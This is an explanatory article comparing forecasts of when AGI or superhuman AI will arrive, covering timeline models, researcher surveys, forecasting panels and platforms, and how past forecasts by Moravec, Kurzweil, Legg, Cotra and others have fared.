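The forecasters had better data on longer tasks and on speed and cost than on the other gaps, and their medians for those two differ by factors of about 1.4 and 2.3. They estimated the other gaps much less rigorously and disagree by a factor of six about working without tests or detailed instructions. Lifland's 80% ranges are also wide. The gaps would add up to about six months if all were at the low end of their ranges and almost 25 years if all were at the high end. The simulation samples the gaps with a positive correlation, because whatever makes one ability hard to achieve probably affects the others too.

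### The critique of the timeline model

Lifland and Jurkovic's other method extends METR's time horizon. It starts from 15 minutes at 80% success in March 2025 and a median doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time stays constant and a 45% chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. (The remaining 10% was for doublings that get slower.) In the second case the doubling times form a geometric series:

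4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + ... = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite at the end of 2028. The table shows when it would reach the levels the two forecasters thought necessary for a superhuman coder. These dates exclude the model's adjustments for cost, speed and AI's help with research.

| Time horizon required | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
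| 1.5 months of work (Jurkovic) | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years of work (Lifland) | Spring 2031 | Spring 2028 |
| Infinite | Never | December 2028 |

The two requirements differ by a factor of 80. Meeting the larger one takes more than two years longer if the doubling time is constant, but only about eight months longer if the doubling time shrinks.

In June 2025 a computational physicist published a long critique of this model. To show how little METR's data constrain the result, he fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to them, each with three adjustable parameters. Both matched the data closely, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. He also objected that every simulation started from a time horizon of exactly 15 minutes although METR's measurement had error bars, that the forecasters had hardly tested the model against past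 data, and that parts of the write-up misdescribed the code.

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it came out. He accepted some of the points and promised to correct the write-up, but disagreed about method. He and Jurkovic had defended the steeper curve partly by analogy with people, for whom the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks, but they conceded that the analogy might not hold for AI.

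Lifland had already revised the model in May after earlier feedback, moving his median from 2027 to 2029 with the time horizon method and from 2028 to 2030 with the list of gaps. In December he and his colleagues disclosed the programming error in how the model estimated AI's speedup of research. If AI currently speeds up progress 1.1x and a superhuman coder would speed it up 8.5x, the formula should give 1.87x at the halfway point, but the code gave 3.06x. Correcting this moved the median by about nine months. They also added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

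The critic was right that the data couldn't determine the curve. That counts equally against a confident forecast of slow progress, since a constant doubling time is also an assumption. The critique mainly undermines the precision of the result. Lifland's revision partly met this objection by widening his 80% range for the time horizon method from 2025–2039 to 2026–2052.

### Asking AI researchers

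Surveys rely on researchers' own estimates rather than a model. In an early survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), the median estimate was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

AI Impacts has since run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. The respondent numbers in the table come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about the latest survey, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

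| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The HLMI dates in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) assume that scientific work continues without major disruption. HLMI means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. A war or a long regulatory halt would therefore delay HLMI without proving the respondents wrong.

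The 50% date for full automation of labour, when machines can take over every occupation, is much later but has also moved earlier, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. The gap between this date and the HLMI date has shrunk from 105 years to 56. Portfolio reports that the survey team still can't fully explain the gap, though they suggest that the different definitions and ways of asking may contribute.

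Question wording affects forecasts even when the milestone stays the same. A survey can ask how likely the milestone is by a given year, or in what year it will reach a given probability. Someone with a settled opinion would give matching answers, but the AI Futures Project notes that the two formats produced very different results in 2023. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing shifts forecasts by 10 to 15 years within a single definition, two to three times the shift in the HLMI date between the last two surveys.

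The trend across the surveys is more trustworthy than any single date, because the effect of wording largely cancels out when researchers answer the same question again. AI Impacts says the 2022 and 2023 questions were mostly identical. But the sample changed from two conferences to six venues, so some of the 12-year shift between those surveys may reflect who answered.

For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. After removing people invited by mistake, it had 1,580 respondents. Portfolio adds that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on. The people who know the most about unreleased models therefore have little influence on the result. They also have more reason than most to believe in rapid progress, so including more of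 them wouldn't necessarily make the survey more accurate.

In a small poll from October 2026, a looser definition of AGI produced much earlier answers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news article, reports that Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of these, 22.3% thought it already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, so the median answer was three to five years. Yet 52.4% also said that AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, so some of those who expected AGI soon must have expected the breakthrough soon too.

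### Panels and forecasting platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. In its June 2026 update, the median expert put AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and they use a demanding definition under which AI must do better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

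The condition makes the dates look earlier than they are. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If half of that probability falls before 2050, the unconditional chance by 2050 is only 40%, and it reaches 50% only after that year. This calculation is approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

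With the phrase "most of the panel would agree", FRI asks experts to predict what panel members will say, since nobody else will be able to settle whether a vaguely defined milestone has happened. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, the average expert expected 23% of panel members to say in 2030 that AI had followed a rapid-progress scenario. FRI first described this figure as the probability of the scenario, then corrected the description after readers objected. The expected share of the panel can differ greatly from the probability. For example, an expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the scenario, and that the other 77% will be right, gives it a probability of zero.

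Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has two long-running questions about AGI with specific criteria. In late July 2026, its forecasters put the first "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first general AI, whose criteria include a robotics test, in October 2032. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus forecasts once put AGI 50 years away and later put it about five years from 2025, even under criteria that include robotics.

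### The dates side by side

The table lists the main forecasts, plus two compute forecasts that the AI Futures Project describes. One is Shane Legg's brain-based forecast, made before he co-founded DeepMind. The other comes from GATE, an Epoch AI model that combines a compute requirement with AI's help in research. Where a forecast has no published range, the last column gives any available probabilities.

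| Method | Milestone | Date made | Median | Range or other probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase (Lifland's overall view) | Superhuman coder | April 2025 | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 (80%) |
| Phase (*Takeoff Forecast*) | Superintelligence, if a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 | April 2025 | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 (80%) |
| Phase (OpenAI's goal) | Automated AI researcher | 2025 | March 2028 (target) | None |
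| Compute (Legg) | Human-level AGI | 2001 | 2028 | None |
| Compute (Cotra) | Transformative AI | 2020 | 2052 | 8% before 2030, 78% before 2100 |
| Compute with feedback (Davidson) | AI that can do all cognitive work | 2023 | About 2040 | None |
| Compute with feedback (GATE) | AGI | 2025 | 2034 | None |
| Compute with feedback (Lifland) | Automated Coder | December 2025 | Mid-2032 | Mid-2027 to 2085 (80%) |
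| Mixed (AI Futures Project) | Superhuman AI Researcher | November 2026 | During 2027 | February 2027 to mid-2028 across methods |
| Survey (AI Impacts) | HLMI | October 2023 | 2047 | 10% by 2027 |
| Survey (AI Impacts) | HLMI | December 2024 | 2042 | None |
| Survey (AI Impacts) | All occupations automatable | December 2024 | 2098 | None |
| Panel (FRI experts) | AGI, if before 2100 | Spring 2026 | 2050 | 80% before 2100 |
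| Panel (FRI superforecasters) | AGI, if before 2100 | Spring 2026 | 2047 | None |
| Platform (Metaculus) | Weakly general AI | July 2026 | August 2028 | None |
| Platform (Metaculus) | General AI | July 2026 | October 2032 | None |

Definitions account for the largest difference. Researchers in the December 2024 survey gave a date of 2042 when asked about tasks and 2098 when asked about occupations. Many of the earliest dates in the table are for AI that automates coding or AI research, while the surveys ask about all human work.

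The effect of method is clearest when one person uses several methods for the same milestone. In April 2025, Lifland's median dates for the superhuman coder were 2027 using the time horizon, 2028 using the list of gaps and 2030 overall. The choice of inputs mattered just as much. FutureSearch's forecasters used the same list of gaps with different inputs and got 2032. The effects of method and definition are harder to separate in the 2026 forecasts. Metaculus's date for general AI is about 15 years earlier than the date from FRI's superforecasters, but Metaculus requires AI to pass a fixed set of tests, which may be much easier than FRI's requirement that it beat most professionals in every desk job.

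If effective compute grows 3.6x a year, it would be well beyond Cotra's evolution anchor by 2050, the FRI experts' date for AGI. The respondents probably expect growth to slow, or think that AGI depends on something other than compute, such as a new idea or better data. Few of them are likely to think that AGI needs more computation than evolution used.

A forecast's age has a large effect on its date within a single series. The HLMI date moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024. The latest survey was 21 months old when AI Impacts published it. In that time, effective compute would grow about 9-fold at 3.6x a year, or about 60-fold at 10.7x. But older forecasts don't always give later dates. Legg's forecast of 2028 is about 25 years old, and the AI Futures Project's dates moved later during 2025 before moving earlier in 2026.

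Some disagreement remains after allowing for all of this. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. One likely reason is that they disagree about how much AI will speed up its own development. *Takeoff Forecast* depends almost entirely on this speed-up. Without the progress multipliers, its median durations would put superintelligence 118 years after the superhuman coder, in 2145, later than any date in the table.

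## Track record of the forecasts

These forecasts can be checked on their inputs, such as compute and its price, on the timing of milestones, such as benchmark scores and company revenue, and on the predicted date of AGI. Decades of data are available for checking the inputs, and events in 2025 and 2026 settled many of the milestone forecasts. Most of the predicted AGI dates are still in the future.

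A single outcome will give only limited evidence about which forecaster is more reliable. Cotra gave transformative AI an 8% chance of arriving before 2030. If it does arrive by then, the credibility of a forecaster who had given it a 50% chance would rise relative to hers by a factor of about six (0.50 ÷ 0.08). If it doesn't, her credibility would rise relative to that forecaster's by a factor of less than two (0.92 ÷ 0.50).

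### Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, forecast when computers would match the brain's processing power. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recounts how his forecast changed.

| Forecast made | Operations per second to match a brain | Machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked microprocessors, built with an effort like the Apollo programme | About 1984 |
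| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, built with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s (book published in 1988) | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | The 2020s |

The first two dates assumed crash programmes that nobody funded, so those forecasts never got a fair test. His estimate of the brain's computing power then rose tenfold twice, but he also expected computer prices to fall faster, so his forecast date hardly moved after the 1980s.

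In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) derived the last estimate from the retina, which detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

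Moravec's price forecast has held up well. Grace (2015) found that hardware cost about $3 per billion FLOP per second, while his trend implied about $1. By her conversion, 10¹⁴ instructions per second is roughly 4 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. Nvidia's RTX 5080 graphics card, released in January 2025 for $999, performs about 5.6 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. The hardware arrived in the decade he named, although the conversion is rough and a graphics card isn't a whole computer.

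Humanlike robots did not arrive with it. Moravec expected AI to improve about as fast as researchers got better hardware, and he thought nobody would dedicate a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to imitating one person. AI companies now spend far more than that on a single training run. He did foresee that large computers would do the training and cheap machines would run the result. He guessed that the training computer might be 1,000 times as powerful as the robot's. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 chips with a combined peak speed about 160,000 times his figure for a brain, and the result wasn't AGI.

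Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, estimated that the brain performs about 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and in 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023. The same graphics card falls short by a factor of about 350 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, though less precise arithmetic narrows the gap. At the recent improvement of 1.3x a year in FLOP per dollar, closing the 350x gap would take 22 years. The deadline for his best-known prediction has not yet passed. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, quote his prediction that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person in conversation.

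Shane Legg's 2001 forecast of human-level AGI in 2028 cannot be judged yet either. Even if AGI arrives then, his reasoning from the brain's speed will still be doubtful. A single H100 chip already reaches 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, Carlsmith's central estimate of that speed, so AI was not held back by a lack of hardware that could run a brain-sized computation.

### Dates that stay twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala drew on a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s. They treated 95 of these as forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive and assigned each a single median date. The most common predicted date was 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made. They found no evidence for the joke that forecasters always expect AI just before their own deaths.

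The paper is also known for its claim that experts' forecasts look no different from those of non-experts. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* attributes that claim to a spreadsheet error. The column that Armstrong and Sotala read as "expert" recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not who made it. Moravec and Kurzweil were each counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by the forecaster's background.

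| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

AGI researchers are the most optimistic of the groups, although the data are sparse. People who choose to work on AGI probably already expected it sooner than others did, so their optimism need not come from better information.

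Recent forecasts have not stayed a fixed number of years away. In the AI Impacts surveys, the predicted time until high-level machine intelligence fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024, far more than the eight years that passed, so respondents were changing their minds. By contrast, a forecaster who always says "about twenty years" will be wrong for decades and then, perhaps, right by accident. A forecast of 15 to 25 years made in 2012, for example, gives 2027 to 2037, a window that contains many of today's forecasts.

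### Where Cotra's inputs went wrong

Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 review of Cotra's report compares her growth rates and Davidson's with Epoch AI's data. In the table, the 2.8x for physical compute is the forecasters' total divided by their rate for algorithms. The last column splits the gap between the two totals on a logarithmic scale.

| Input | Forecast growth per year | Measured growth per year | Share of the gap |
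|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 2.8x | 3.6x | 23% |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3x | 3.0x | 77% |
| Effective compute | 3.6x | 10.7x | 100% |

The share for algorithms is log(3.0 ÷ 1.3) ÷ log(10.7 ÷ 3.6), or about 0.77. Cotra and Davidson came close on both spending and hardware prices, even though their forecasts predate most of the data centre boom. They left out the growing length of training runs, which accounts for much of the remaining gap in physical compute.

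The 2025 re-run of Davidson's model instead compares 2.5x with 12x. The 2.5x comes from the interactive model's default settings before AI attracts extra investment, when physical compute roughly doubles each year and algorithms improve by about 1.25x. The 12x is the same 3x for algorithms multiplied by 4x for physical compute, the low end of Epoch AI's recommended 4x to 5x. Algorithms account for about 56% of the gap. They are the largest error in both comparisons, but physical compute accounts for a much larger share of the gap in the second.

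Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress for two reasons. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, which implies progress of about 1.7x a year. She then lowered that rate to about 1.3x, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative model that nobody has built. She also thought such a model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment accounts for about a third of the error and her choice of source for the rest. Astral Codex Ten suggests that image recognition was an easy task on which researchers had already found the simplest savings, so progress there was slower than at the frontier.

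The 3.0x figure treated here as correct is only one estimate. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that algorithms improved by about 2.1x a year, effective compute grew about 7.6x a year, and Cotra's error was smaller. Byrnes's estimate of 1.3x a year equals Cotra's, though it covers only the learning algorithm. Most published estimates support calling her figure wrong, but the size of the error remains uncertain.

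### Whether one bad number spoiled a sound method

Astral Codex Ten concludes that Cotra got almost everything right but that one mistaken parameter ruined the forecast. Her own model gives this some support. With algorithmic progress sped up to 2.7x a year and everything else unchanged, her medium-horizon training run becomes affordable in 2031 instead of 2047.

The review's main evidence is weaker. It says that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 with Epoch AI's data. But the re-run that produced this date also cut the compute requirement by a factor of 5,000, and faster growth alone moved the date only from 2040 to late 2034. Correcting the growth rates therefore accounts for much of the change, but the 2030 date also depends on the new compute requirement, which is much more doubtful.

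Astral Codex Ten says that 2030 "matches the current vibes". This means the date agrees with other forecasts, many of which rely on the same Epoch AI data and on models built like Cotra's. If those forecasts share a mistake, correcting an old forecast to match them will reproduce it.

The compute requirement has hardly been testable so far. Developers have passed only the lowest anchor's median, and nothing observed yet shows which of the higher anchors is right. Today's data would look the same whether the requirement was correct or ten thousand times too low.

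Astral Codex Ten notes that the extreme anchors roughly cancel, leaving an average near the most plausible one, and that this may have been "just good luck". The audit therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the review draws. Cotra forecast spending and prices well and algorithmic progress badly, while her method for setting the compute requirement has neither succeeded nor failed.

In his criticism of Cotra's report, Yudkowsky argued that AGI would come sooner than she expected, either because deep learning would succeed quickly or because researchers would find a new paradigm first. Astral Codex Ten credits him with getting the direction right. Forecasts have since moved toward earlier dates, but only the arrival of AGI could show that he was right about the timing.

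### Benchmarks and revenue in 2025

Forecasts of milestones can be checked sooner. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
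| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

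The respondents did well on two benchmarks, were somewhat too optimistic about software repairs and underestimated the other two. They underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But many also expected revenue to grow two- or threefold, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even with the right starting figure, they would have predicted at most about $19 billion.

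These respondents were not typical, as AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and X posts, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Some also answered after OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24% on FrontierMath, up from a previous record of 2%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that o3 had already beaten the earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. The close match on FrontierMath is therefore partly due to late answers.

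People who expected machine intelligence by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than others did, but they were no more accurate overall. Those who expected it later were very slightly more accurate, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Accuracy on next year's benchmarks is therefore little help in choosing between AGI forecasts, because two people can agree on the scores and still disagree about how much they have to do with general intelligence.

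### Todd's review

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares forecasts with actual AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Many of the forecasts come from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which Todd joined in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
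| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters); 6 hours (Todd) | Reached 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

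Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than those of most panel members but still far too low. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment so far, so they erred more on its capabilities and revenue than on its wider economic effects.

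He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also extrapolated low scores in a straight line. Benchmark scores usually follow a curve on which going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a test with very low scores can be much closer to saturation than it looks.

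The largest error concerns mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians haven't formally validated the proof, and Todd notes that doing so could take several years. If the proof is correct, the survey's median was about 28 years too late.

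The same survey's median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2042. A machine that does every task better than people would also do mathematics better, so the two medians are hard to reconcile. Different question formats may explain part of the contradiction, as they do elsewhere in these surveys, but the contradiction suggests that many respondents hadn't thought through what their dates implied. Todd had given only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

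Researchers' forecasts of smaller steps have looked more accurate. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* revisited 32 milestones from the 2016 survey about six years later and found, as a broad first impression, that the experts had been "just right". This doesn't conflict with Todd's finding, because that survey ended before the progress he measures, and forecasters can be well calibrated while a trend is steady but fall behind when it speeds up.

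Because Todd reviewed the forecasts in October, before their December 2026 deadline, forecasters also look slower than they may turn out to be. A reviewer can call a forecast too slow as soon as a benchmark passes the predicted level, but can't call one too fast until the deadline. For example, Todd says his own median forecast of $225 billion for the revenue of frontier AI companies at the end of 2026 may prove too high, but in October it didn't yet count as a miss.

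### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*'s forecasters have graded their story twice. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a pace of 100% means events are happening on the story's schedule. The first grading put the pace of its quantitative predictions at about 65%. At that pace, an event the story sets in April 2027, 24 months after its publication, would happen about 37 months after publication, in May 2028.

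That figure depends on how the graders combine the predictions. Averaging over categories gave 58% to 66%. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75% or 84%, but seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, and the graders didn't want one subject to count for so much.

The results for individual predictions varied:

- The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a forecast of 85%.
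- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
- The leading company was at most about two months ahead of its rivals, while the story gave it a lead of three to nine months.
- The 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace in a central run of the team's model, but at only 66% of the pace in the graph they had published, which contained an error.

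The last item shows how much freedom the graders had. A reader who trusted the published graph would call the forecast too fast, but the forecasters could fairly say their model predicted the trend almost exactly.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. AI progress had probably sped up, but the graders had also dropped the compute predictions for late 2025 and the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, which was one of the story's clearest misses. The two grades therefore don't show how much of the increase came from faster progress.

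The story also predicted that China would merge its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, which did not happen. The forecasters' largest quantitative error was about how much the American public would worry about AI, though they now suspect they chose a poor measure. They also doubted that AI companies were as secure as the story had predicted.

Revenue grew faster than *AI 2027* predicted. According to Todd, the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. AI's contribution to research may have caught up with the scenario, which had AI speeding up software research 1.9x by the end of 2026. The first grading put this measure well behind schedule, but METR's October assessment of Anthropic suggested a speed-up of about 1.7x. Given the doubts about METR's figure, this supports the forecast but doesn't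 confirm it.

The AI Futures Project also uses the pace of progress to forecast. If progress continues at 75% of the scenario's pace, it expects the Automated Coder in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. These dates assume that later events in the scenario will be delayed by the same proportion as earlier ones. But the scenario's first two years consist mostly of steady growth, while 2027 depends on AI accelerating its own development, so accuracy on the first part is limited evidence of accuracy on the second.

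### Forecasts that were too fast

Many older forecasts erred in the other direction and were too optimistic. Armstrong and Sotala cite a 2011 prediction that AI would be replacing scientists and other thinking professions within a decade, which had not happened by 2021. Alan Turing expected that by 2000 machines would fool judges about 30% of the time in a short conversation, which was also too optimistic.

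*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* finds that forecasters in an earlier tournament, which offered prize money, underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in compute, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Its writer warns that nobody else had thoroughly checked the results. Still, they are a reason not to assume that forecasters who underestimate capabilities will also underestimate inputs.

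Company leaders are the main recent group that Todd finds too optimistic. In April 2024, Elon Musk of xAI said that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive in 2025, and within two years at most. Both dates have passed. In November 2026, the best available models still did not do Epoch AI's real tasks to the standard it expects of its employees, which is much less demanding than being smarter than the smartest human.

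Musk and other company leaders benefit when investors expect rapid progress, and most of their public statements include no probability or precise test. People remember the boldest statements best, so the famous misses may make the group look worse than it is. Todd finds that in short-range predictions about products and benchmarks, events that company leaders expected within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months. Tripling Musk's two-year limit would likewise extend it to April 2030, but nobody has tested whether AGI forecasts slip by the same factor.
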